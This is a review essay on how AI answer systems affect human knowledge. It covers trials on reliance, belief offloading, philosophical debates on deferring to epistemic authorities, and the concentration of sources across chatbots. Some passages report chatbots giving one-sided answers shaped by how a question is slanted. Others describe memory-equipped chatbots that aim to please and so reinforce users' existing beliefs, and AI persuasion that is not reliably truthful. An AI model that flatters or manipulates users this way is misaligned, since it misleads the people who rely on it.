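*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 participants in total, that tested what happens when people lose an AI system's help. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems, which they could solve or skip.

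| Final problems | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped (AI group / no-AI group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants in the other group who had copied the AI's answers. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap between the groups in solving problems then shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping them was no longer statistically significant.

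How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and deprive people of the chance to find out what they can do alone. A less worrying explanation is that participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, and some may have resented doing by hand what a tool had just done for them. The trials tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, so they can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

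A high-school trial gives stronger evidence that practising with AI can impair learning. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students partly reduced the harm.

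These results apply only indirectly to reading summaries. People learn to add fractions by practising, and a tool that adds them removes that practice. Someone who reads an AI Overview about heat pumps isn't usually trying to acquire a skill. Even the reading comprehension trial used AI to answer test questions, not to explain a subject. The closest parallel is finding and comparing sources, a skill that users don't practise when a synthesis system does the work. People who rarely practise it may become worse at it or less willing to try, but the trials didn't measure that.

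### Belief offloading and the family doctor

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) is about people who let AI draw their conclusions as well as do their work. It defines belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief. This is a special case of cognitive offloading, which also includes saving passwords on a computer. A belief differs from a stored password because people reason from it and act on it.

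Their account has three conditions. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of how the system presented, combined or recommended it (dependence). They must reason from it or act on it (commitment). It must continue to guide them afterwards (persistence). In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and learns only months later that ALDI would have suited them better. If they had asked about prices and quality and then chosen ALDI, they would have offloaded the search but not the decision.

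Ordinary reliance on a doctor meets all three conditions. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that their blood pressure is high enough to need a daily tablet. The patient believes this because the doctor said so, starts taking the tablet and is still taking it five years later. Few people would see anything wrong with that.

Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish belief offloading from human testimony. They argue that a person giving testimony passes on a belief held elsewhere, while an AI system generates or frames a claim that the user wouldn't have reached alone. But a doctor also does this when combining a patient's readings and medical history with a clinical guideline to reach a conclusion that the patient couldn't have reached. Doctors differ from chatbots in other ways, for example because they can lose their licence, but those differences affect whether the patient's trust is justified,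 not whether the patient has offloaded a belief.

The concept is therefore more useful as a description than as a warning. Offloading becomes riskier when people do it without noticing (the paper discusses this as unintentional offloading), when they build further beliefs on the original one, or when circumstances change. For example, a patient who knows only that they need a blood pressure tablet may not ask about the dose after losing 20 kilos, because they don't understand that weight affects blood pressure.

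### When plausibility replaces evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the name "Epistemia" for a condition in which a text's plausibility replaces evaluation of its claims, giving users "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

Quattrociocchi and colleagues begin their argument with the fact that language models produce true and false sentences by the same process. This is a fair description of a model writing from memory. The argument is less convincing for a system that searches, runs calculations and revises its draft using the results, because these steps can check a claim even if the software has no beliefs. The researchers regard such additions as only a partial remedy, and worry that the additions make answers more persuasive without making the system able to judge.

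The next premise is that human judgement does involve evaluation. People perceive the world directly, remember events, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure, and care about the consequences of being wrong. They can also decline to judge. The paper lists seven such differences between people and language models. This is a reasonable description of what people can do, but they often don't do it.

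Another premise of the argument is that readers tend to treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker is reliable. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs give this premise limited support, because fluent messages without evidence changed few people's minds. But invented references raised trust as much as real ones, so readers do accept other surface signs of reliability.

Finally, a synthesis system gives users a finished answer that they can accept without assessing it, and there is good evidence that they often do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles. Compared with having no AI, correct advice improved their scores and faulty advice lowered them. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to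 wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", because the AI's answer replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, and that it becomes more dangerous as systems improve. This follows only if skipping the evaluation is a harm in itself. It can be for someone who needs to defend a decision or notice when the answer no longer applies, though it plainly isn't for someone who wants a pharmacy's opening hours.

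Cabitza and Colombo replied in July in *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), accepting the warning but rejecting the comparison behind it. In their view, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person with instruments, colleagues and institutions to a language model on its own. Human knowledge has always relied on outside help, including archives, diagrams and other people's testimony. A telescope doesn't see and a database doesn't remember, but both contribute to knowledge when people check their results and take responsibility for using them. People on their own are also often overconfident and confuse correlation with cause. Written records, replication and hostile reviewers make them more reliable.

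Cabitza and Colombo give the example of two clinicians who use the same model. One uses it as a general chatbot, while the other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's own text, shows where sources conflict, and makes the clinician verify and sign each claim before it enters the medical record. The second system doesn't improve the model's judgement, but it makes the output much easier to check and makes someone responsible for it.

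This is a convincing answer to the claim that the problem lies in the model's architecture. It is less reassuring about everyday use, because a person who asks a chatbot about a rash is in much the same position as the first clinician, but without medical training. Cabitza and Colombo recognise this danger, noting that a correct statement can still mislead if it presents a disputed interpretation as settled or hides how the evidence was produced.

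### What people do with the time they save

People who get quick answers to easy questions have more time for harder ones. If they use the time that way, they could understand more overall, even if they learn a little less from each answer. Similarly, students who use calculators can work on problems that would otherwise involve too much arithmetic, although they still need to understand what to calculate.

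There is some evidence that people who use language models explore more widely. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings as consistent with this link. The link may exist partly because curious people may be quicker to adopt a new tool. Google's report that people ask longer questions in AI Mode also fits the idea, but a longer question isn't necessarily a harder one, and asking it doesn't guarantee that the person understands the answer.

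Some evidence points the other way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's launch. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The students may have used the saved time to learn something else, but data from one platform can't show that. In most of Melumad and Yun's experiments, people using a chatbot could have spent the time they saved asking it more questions, but on average they stopped sooner than people using web links. The participants were paid and had no particular reason to continue, so someone planning a real garden might behave differently.

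None of these experiments was a direct test, which would give people the same total time with a chatbot or a search engine, let them choose what to investigate, and check a few weeks later what they could explain and apply.

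## When it is reasonable to take a synthesised answer on trust

A patient can reasonably take a daily blood pressure tablet on a doctor's word. They have no laboratory and no time to read decades of trials, and they rely on others for nearly everything else they know, including their own date of birth. The philosopher John Hardwig called this epistemic dependence in a 1985 paper that Marchal and colleagues cite. Experts depend on others too, since a cardiologist who prescribes the tablet hasn't rerun the trials. A general objection to synthesis systems therefore has to be that they haven't earned their users' trust, or that users can't tell whether they have, rather than simply that users believe things without checking them.

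### Granted and deserved authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word people take, or have good reason to take, in place of their own judgement. People may grant authority to a source that doesn't deserve it, or withhold it from one that does. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, therefore distinguishes being believed to know much more than someone else from actually doing so, and calls a source that meets both conditions a recognised authority. Bartsch, Neuberger and colleagues, in *Epistemic authority in the digital public sphere*, also require both conditions.

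An authority has to be substantially more reliable than the person who trusts it. In Jäger's example, someone who is right 80% of the time is not an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority is also limited to a particular subject and period. A doctor whose advice used to be sound, but who now tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, is no longer an authority for that patient.

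People seem to grant authority to chatbots readily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts chatbots with clocks, maps and calculators, which people trust because of their design and calibration. A chatbot's humanlike language encourages users to credit it with a mind, and then with a better mind than their own. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, point out that students already use chatbots to judge whether they have understood a topic, though no school or examining body has given chatbots that role. Neither paper shows that the authority is undeserved. Whether it is deserved depends on how often the chatbot is right about the kind of question the user is asking, compared with the user and with anyone else they could ask.

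### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose a source does deserve authority. Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) contains the most debated account of what people should then do with their own opinions. According to its preemption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it instead of being "simply added to them". Zagzebski holds that I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that believing them is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. (An alternative test is whether the resulting belief is more likely to survive my own careful reflection.)

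A patient who feels fine may doubt that they need the tablet. Under the preemption thesis, they should stop using that feeling as evidence once the doctor has given a diagnosis, though they needn't forget it.

The main argument for this comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and is known as the track-record argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than I am.
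2. If I always adopt the authority's view, I will be right as often as the authority.
3. If I weigh my own reasons against the authority's view, I will sometimes override it, and this will make me right less often.
4. I should form my beliefs in whatever way makes me right most often.
5. I should therefore let the authority's view replace my own reasons.

The third premise is the weak one. It fails when my own reasons help me recognise the authority's mistakes, which they can sometimes do even if I know far less overall. A patient knows less medicine than the doctor but may know that they ran for a bus just before the blood pressure reading.

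Jäger's first objection is that authorities are not omniscient, so they may lack good reasons that a layperson has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told Bocheński to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, which was probably wise, but the instructor, despite their experience, may not have considered what the trainee had.

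Defenders of preemption reply that a question falls outside an authority's field when the layperson has an equally good way of answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight but I see nothing in a clear sky, I can trust my eyes, because the astronomer is no longer my authority on this point. Jäger finds it odd that, on this view, the astronomer would also lose their authority if I looked up and saw the comet as predicted.

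Jäger's earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that preemption is especially implausible where the person and the authority already agree. Someone who believes something for good reasons would have to stop basing the belief on those reasons after learning that an expert shares it. They would keep the belief but lose their understanding of why it is true. Good teachers, by contrast, want pupils to see which of their own reasons hold up and why.

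Jennifer Lackey raises a different problem, which is that someone who grew up among extremists may sincerely judge the group's leaders more likely to be right than they are themselves. If they then set aside their own reasons, they lose whatever might have shown them the mistake. Jäger answers that such leaders don't know more, so they aren't authorities and nobody owes them deference. This defends the thesis where authority is deserved, but it doesn't help the follower, who can't tell whether it is. Jäger lists Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) among the works arguing that it is never right to replace one's own reasons with an authority's view.

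### Authority without beliefs

Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) asks whether software can be an epistemic authority. On the standard view it can't, because an authority has to know or understand more than the person who defers to it, and software has no beliefs and so no knowledge. Yet people consult chatbots much as they consult experts. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: deny that AI systems have authority, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On the new definition, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what one believes, and the outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to what is true.

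Critics think this concedes too much to AI systems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a language model produces convincing answers without any of the processes by which people form and test beliefs. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that even a highly accurate system cannot have genuine expertise. Mizrahi calls language models "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without regard for truth, and concludes that they don't merit epistemic respect.

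Marchal and colleagues give the standard reply that, on a reliabilist view, justification depends on how dependably a process leads to truth, so an AI system's outputs can be justified even if it has no understanding or intentions. Hauswald, replying to Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in early 2026, asks in his title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. There is no obvious reason why there shouldn't be. A computer-generated tide table has no regard for truth, but it is reasonable to plan a beach walk by it.

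Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. This is a fair objection to the use of the word "authority", but relying on the rings is no less reasonable because of it. Bell would keep the old definitions and reason about an AI system as if it were a human informant, except where a difference between them affects the question.

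People who don know enough to answer a question often hesitate, contradict themselves or admit that they aren't sure. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems lack these signs of failure. This is too sweeping, since current chatbots can express doubt, but their expressed doubt is a poor guide to their reliability. In the DeepTRACE tests, for example, Copilot's answers were cautiously worded but one-sided. A system can be reliable without having beliefs, but its lack of beliefs makes it harder for users to notice when a generally reliable system has stopped being reliable.

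### Nobody to answer for the answer

Another objection, made in *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), is that nobody can hold a machine to account for what it asserts, and that its assertions can therefore justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them. Li and colleagues describe what is missing in the case of education. A student can dispute a teacher's judgement by asking for the reasoning, consulting another teacher or appealing, but has no such procedure for disputing a chatbot's.

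Accountability gives speakers a reason to be careful, which makes them more likely to be right. Good test results can also show that a source is likely to be right, so Sparrow et al. go too far if they mean that no unaccountable source can justify a belief. For example, a walker whose unsigned old map has been correct at every turn can reasonably follow it at the next one. But accountability also gives people a remedy when a source is wrong, which test results cannot provide. That remedy matters far more to someone about to sign a lease than to someone who wants to know the height of a mountain.

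### Judging a record by subject

In practice, the most troublesome objection is that laypeople can't judge how good a system is on their particular subject. Bell describes Hauswald's version of the problem, in which a layperson has to choose between two AI systems that disagree. Alvin Goldman studied the same choice between human experts and suggested considering each expert's past record, interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them.

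Agreement between sources, published records and personal experience are all harder to use as grounds for trust with AI. Agreement between two systems is weak confirmation if both learned from much the same text. Published records are mostly averages over questions that somebody else chose, and that choice is probably one reason two audits of Google's health overviews got such different results. Personal experience can also mislead, because people can judge a system's answers only on subjects they already know, which are seldom the ones they need help with.

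Choosing between human experts poses a similar difficulty. Someone who relies on a published record has to trust whoever compiled it, and *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) argues that the criteria for choosing experts extend our trust rather than remove the need for it. But patients have some help, because examiners and licensing bodies have sorted doctors by specialty before any patient meets one, whereas a general chatbot answers questions on cardiology, tenancy and tax through the same interface.

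Laypeople can make some checks that require no expertise. Jäger lists three from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann: whether other authorities disagree, whether the source has made logical mistakes, and whether its claim implies something false in another field. Users can also learn which kinds of question a system answers badly.

### What selective deference is worth

Suppose a volunteer at a housing advice desk has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions in a year. Working alone, the volunteer would get 60% right. A synthesis system would get 90% right overall, but only 55% on laws that changed in the past few months. If 200 of the questions are about those laws, the system would get 110 of them right, and 790 of the other 800.

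| Policy | Right on 800 ordinary questions | Right on 200 new-law questions | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Always defer | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Defer except on new law | 790 | 120 | 910 |
| Defer except on 200 questions picked at random | 728 | 112 | 840 |
| Defer, but ask a lawyer about new law | 790 | 180 | 970 |

Always deferring is much better than never deferring, as Raz would predict. Deferring selectively gives only ten more correct answers than always deferring, because the volunteer is hardly better than the system on new law.

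Suppose the volunteer knows that the system has a weakness but can't recognise the questions it affects. If they override the system on 200 questions at random, they get 60 fewer correct answers than if they always defer. On average, each override gains 0.05 correct answers if the question is about new law and loses 0.3875 if it isn't. Overriding therefore improves on always deferring only if at least 89% of the questions they override are about new law. The track-record argument is close to right for someone with no better source than their own hunches.

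Recognising the questions the system answers badly helps mainly because the user can take them elsewhere. If the volunteer passes the 200 new-law questions to a lawyer who is right 90% of the time, total errors fall from 100 to 30. A volunteer who can't recognise these questions loses this benefit and will also treat every answer as 90% reliable, even though 90 of the system's 100 errors fall in this fifth of the questions, where it is right only 55% of the time.

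The same numbers help with the dispute over preemption. If the volunteer and the system make their mistakes independently, the system is right 93% of the time when the volunteer's own answer agrees with it, and 86% when it doesn't. Either way the volunteer should give the system's answer, so Raz is right about which answer to adopt. But the volunteer's own answer should still affect how confident they are. Jäger reports a more general argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that an authority's view together with an independent reason supports a belief better than the authority's view alone. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to look further, especially if a tenant could lose their home.

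### When a convincing argument is no longer evidence

People who don't want to defer can ask for the arguments and judge those instead. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that AI may weaken this alternative too. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If their arguments become common, being convinced by an argument will no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Learning that a room has red lighting, for example, removes the reason for thinking its walls are red.

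Suppose human writers can find a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A reader who starts out undecided about a claim and finds the argument for it convincing should be 75% confident that it is true, since 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75. If an AI system can find convincing arguments for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the same reader should be only 51% confident. The AI's argument might feel more convincing, but it would provide almost no evidence that the claim was true. Readers who couldn't tell which arguments came from AI would have to discount the human ones as well.

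The premise about persuasive power is a forecast. *Sophistry on steroids?* concludes from recent research that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, and treats some of the worries as overblown. But the problem arises even without superhuman persuasion if a system can argue about equally well for true and false claims. In the conspiracy experiments, the standard version of GPT-4o promoted the theories almost as effectively as it argued against them, but requiring it to be accurate cut its power to promote them by more than half. How far AI arguments count as evidence therefore depends heavily on how truthful developers make their systems.

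Not every belief formed by argument is at risk, since a reader who can verify each step of a short proof doesn't depend on finding it persuasive. The danger is greater with long arguments about medicine, history or policy, which most people judge by their general plausibility. Readers of such arguments also rely on cues about the writer. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eli Alshanetsky agrees that an expert's choice of words has epistemic value. When a historian writes "probably", for example, the word may reflect years of archival research. If arguments do become weaker evidence, people will have a greater need for sources with a known record and for ways to identify them.

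### Conditions for deferring, and which ones users can check

Lange rejects the rule that an AI system's output should replace all of one's own reasons. One danger is that users of a very successful system will assume it has already considered their reasons. Lange would have people defer to a system with a proven advantage unless the question falls outside the area where it has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider. Lange presents this as weighing the output alongside one's own reasons, but it works more like preemption with exceptions, because the user simply defers when none of the exceptions applies. The housing example suggests that this is about right for most people.

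Few current systems meet Lange's standard. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one well-defined task, have been tested in clinical trials and leave clinicians a way to question odd results. A general chatbot has no such well-defined task. But the standard is too demanding for everyday questions, where the alternative to a chatbot is often a guess or the first link on a results page. It makes more sense to compare a system with what the person would realistically use instead.

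| Condition for deferring | Can users check it today? |
|---|---|
| The system does better than the user's realistic alternatives on this kind of question | Rarely. Most published tests give averages, often for a model that the company has since replaced |
| The question isn't of a kind that such systems handle badly | Often. Users can see that a question is contested, very recent or dependent on the details of their own case |
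| No comparably reliable source disagrees | Usually, by opening an official page or asking a professional |
| The system had the relevant facts | Partly. Users can supply facts about themselves but can't see which pages the system left out |
| Nobody has slanted the answer for their own benefit | Hardly ever |

Users can't satisfy the first condition themselves, which is one reason Marchal and colleagues want developers to demonstrate their systems' competence. The others are easier to act on. Asking the same question with the opposite slant takes seconds and would have exposed the one-sided answers about bottled water. Adding a missing fact, such as an existing kidney problem, is just as quick.

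How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who isn't sure whether last night's rice is safe can throw it away and lose little. A mistake about whether to stop taking a blood pressure tablet could do much more harm, and the right answer depends on details the person may not know to mention. They should ask a doctor or pharmacist, even if the system is right nine times out of ten.

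## What it means for epistemic authority to be concentrated

Epistemic authority is concentrated when many people rely on a few sources, or on sources controlled by a few parties, for their beliefs on many subjects. Concentration can make second opinions less useful. A second doctor asked about a blood pressure tablet may notice what the first doctor missed, but asking a second chatbot may help much less, because both chatbots could be running on the same model, searching the same index or relying on the same web page. Concentration can happen at four layers.

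| Layer | What users share | How a fault spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The firm that sets the defaults and the hidden instructions | A change of policy affects every product the firm runs |
| Underlying model | The language model that writes the answers | A gap in training affects every product built on the model |
| Search index | The stored record of web pages | Every product that uses the index misses the same pages |
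| Cited sources | The pages that answers draw on | A mistake on one page reaches the users of several companies |

Concentration can differ between layers. Microsoft launched its Copilot chatbot on OpenAI's models, so two companies' products shared a model. Systems that share a search index can still cite different sources. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) put 1,000 questions such as "Best reviewed airlines this season" to Google and four AI systems. The sites the AI systems cited overlapped little with Google's top ten results, even for Gemini, which was using Google Search.

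### Counting effective sources

The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. Suppose four companies answer 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of a country's questions. The sum is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.535. It would be 0.25 if the four had equal shares, and 1 if one company answered everything. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number of sources, which here is about 1.9, so this market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two companies.

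The available figures for real companies allow only a rough calculation. Three of the four services with more than a billion users belong to Google. The fourth is ChatGPT, whose search-like queries OpenAI puts at about a fifth of Google's volume. If these were the only two companies, Google would have five-sixths of the total, and the effective number would be 1.4. But many Google searches produce no AI answer. If 42% produce one, as in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, Google's share falls to about two-thirds and the effective number rises to 1.8. Including other companies would raise it further.

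The search index is harder to assess because companies seldom say whose index an answer drew on. There is more evidence about citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that 25 domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. ChatGPT's effective number of domains is therefore between about 11, if one domain received nearly all of that 30%, and about 280, if the 25 shared it equally. Both figures are far higher than the effective number of companies.

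*Don't Measure Once* (2026) makes citations look more concentrated because it uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every cited domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one domain gets nearly all of them. For commercial questions in early 2026, the coefficient averaged 0.715 across four systems and was highest for Google's AI Mode, at 0.782. Having many sites with only one or two citations each raises the coefficient, even if hundreds of other sites are cited often.

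The sites cited most differ from system to system. According to data from November 2026 in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube most often on ordinary searches in six sectors, including health care and finance, and Google's own domain most often in two more. Google owns YouTube, so the most cited site in all eight sectors belonged to Google. Perplexity cited Wikipedia most, and Gemini cited Reddit most. ChatGPT's most cited site varied by sector, and for health care it was that of the US Food and Drug Administration. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that each system favours a small set of domains, but that most systems cite many domains that the others rarely or never use.

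An AI system can, however, cite different sources and still give similar answers. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated the same requests to ChatGPT and compared the ranked lists it gave. Even when ChatGPT ran the same search both times, it cited different domains in about 64% of the pairs. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, average similarity was 0.82 when the domains matched and 0.77 when they didn't.

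### The argument against concentration

The case that concentration is dangerous runs roughly as follows:

1. A few systems inform very many people.
2. These systems tend to make the same mistakes and to frame subjects in the same way.
3. Users seldom notice the mistakes or move to another system.
4. The companies' accountability doesn't match their influence.
5. Mistakes therefore spread widely, and people are slow to correct them.

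An obvious reply is that society has coped before with a few sources informing many people. A handful of broadcasters once supplied most television news, Google's ranking determined which pages most searchers saw, and Wikipedia gave everyone the same article.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that AI may differ from broadcasting because a chatbot's answers are private. When a broadcaster says something false, its competitors hear it and can object in public, but no one person sees enough of a chatbot's answers to notice a pattern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that a few similar models will narrow the range of ways people describe issues, though they don't expect AI to convert everyone to one ideology. Research found that older media changed opinions only modestly but had more influence over which issues people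 thought about and how they described them.

The point about privacy is convincing, since Wikipedia's mistakes are public. Google's ranking was less open, but it led people to pages by authors who sometimes disagreed. The breadth of AI's influence is less new, since search engines and Wikipedia already covered nearly every subject.

### Whether rival systems make the same mistakes

If ChatGPT is wrong about something, Gemini may be right, so competition could protect users who consult both. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes.

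*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them.

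Models may also agree on a wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data, allowing for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how the models had answered it, so blind spots the models share would also make questions look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

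This dispute over the explanation matters less to someone seeking a second opinion, because two systems that are misled in the same way give the same wrong answer whatever the reason. It matters more when comparing AI with people, who might have been misled too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even stronger link between models' forecasts. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. The study used old models, and its method probably inflates the figure for AI. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event gives almost every forecaster a large error in the same direction.

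Evidence from shopping advice suggests that competition between AI providers can give users more options without correcting the omissions that providers share. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that rival providers recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same lesser-known ones. A user who consults two providers may still never hear of a small firm that both leave out.

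### How similar the answers are

The best-known study of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues. It gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and asked for 50 responses to each. A program scored how similar the responses were in meaning, and the average between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

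In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had used as a reference point responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. (The current version of their paper says this comparison isn't a matched baseline.) Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level they used to test for convergence. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

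Some of it remains unexplained, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 new metaphors compared time to a river, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither study collected human responses, and people might also favour the river comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but this doesn't rule one out.

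Metaphors are also a poor guide to what people learn about the world. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made a more relevant comparison by counting factual claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, grouped 70 million claims by meaning, and calculated an effective number of distinct claims per topic, using a formula that gives rare claims more weight than the sum of squares does. Newer models generally scored higher, and retrieval raised scores further. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110.

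Hardly anyone reads 40 search results, so the gap reflects what a whole population could encounter rather than what one reader misses. Coverage was also uneven. For five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval underuse the variety in the documents they fetch, so adding sources may not be enough.

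Similarity doesn't always matter. In a study of computer code, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) points out that programmers who share an arbitrary default may still solve problems in different ways. If a million people learn the same correct storage time for rice, their agreement does no harm. Uniformity does more harm where the answer is uncertain or depends on values, because other people's different conclusions are then useful evidence.

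### Personalised answers

Personalisation may create the opposite problem, in which people who use the same system come to believe different things. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this mathematically for writing style. In the model, writers who all use one shared system converge on a single norm, while those with personalised systems each settle into a separate style.

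The same may be true of beliefs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how a chatbot that remembers its user and aims to please could gradually strengthen the user's existing beliefs. They say this would become a social problem only if such memory became widespread, chatbots displaced sources that expose people to disagreement, and companies gained more from keeping users than from correcting them. They also note that earlier fears about filter bubbles were overstated. But even without memory, GPT-5 gave largely opposite cases about bottled water depending on how the question was slanted.

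Both effects could occur together, with people using the same few framings to defend increasingly fixed positions. Personalisation is therefore a good objection to the prediction that everyone will end up thinking alike. But it does not reduce concentration at the company layer, because one firm would still decide how the system adapts to each person. That control matters more if someone wants to steer the answers.

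### Noticing mistakes and fixing them

Users seem poor at noticing mistakes. In Li and Aral's experiment, invented references raised people's trust as much as real ones. When an answer leaves out a fact, readers see no sign of the omission. Many users also didn't choose the system. In *Invisible prescribers*, an opinion piece for doctors, Van Kolfschooten and Gross point out that users can't permanently turn off AI Overviews, and that most people who search Google for health advice never decided to consult an AI.

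People can leave a dominant product. ChatGPT gained its users while Google was dominant, which shows that people will change their habits for a product they prefer. But they have no reason to switch over a mistake that nobody notices.

Concentration can make a mistake quicker to fix once the company knows about it. Google can change an overview for everyone at once, whereas nobody can correct ten thousand separate web pages. Corrections can still be slow, because mistakes in private answers take longer to come to light. The fix also doesn't reach people who have already read the wrong answer, while a newspaper can print a correction where its regular readers may see it.

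### Ozturkcan on credit and accountability

Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that concentration wrongs people as well as misleading them. In the paper's opening example, a student searches for a health condition and reads a summary without seeing who wrote the material behind it. The platform then receives the trust its sources earned. Ozturkcan calls platforms "epistemic agents" in the limited sense that their design affects whom people believe, and holds the people and organisations behind them responsible.

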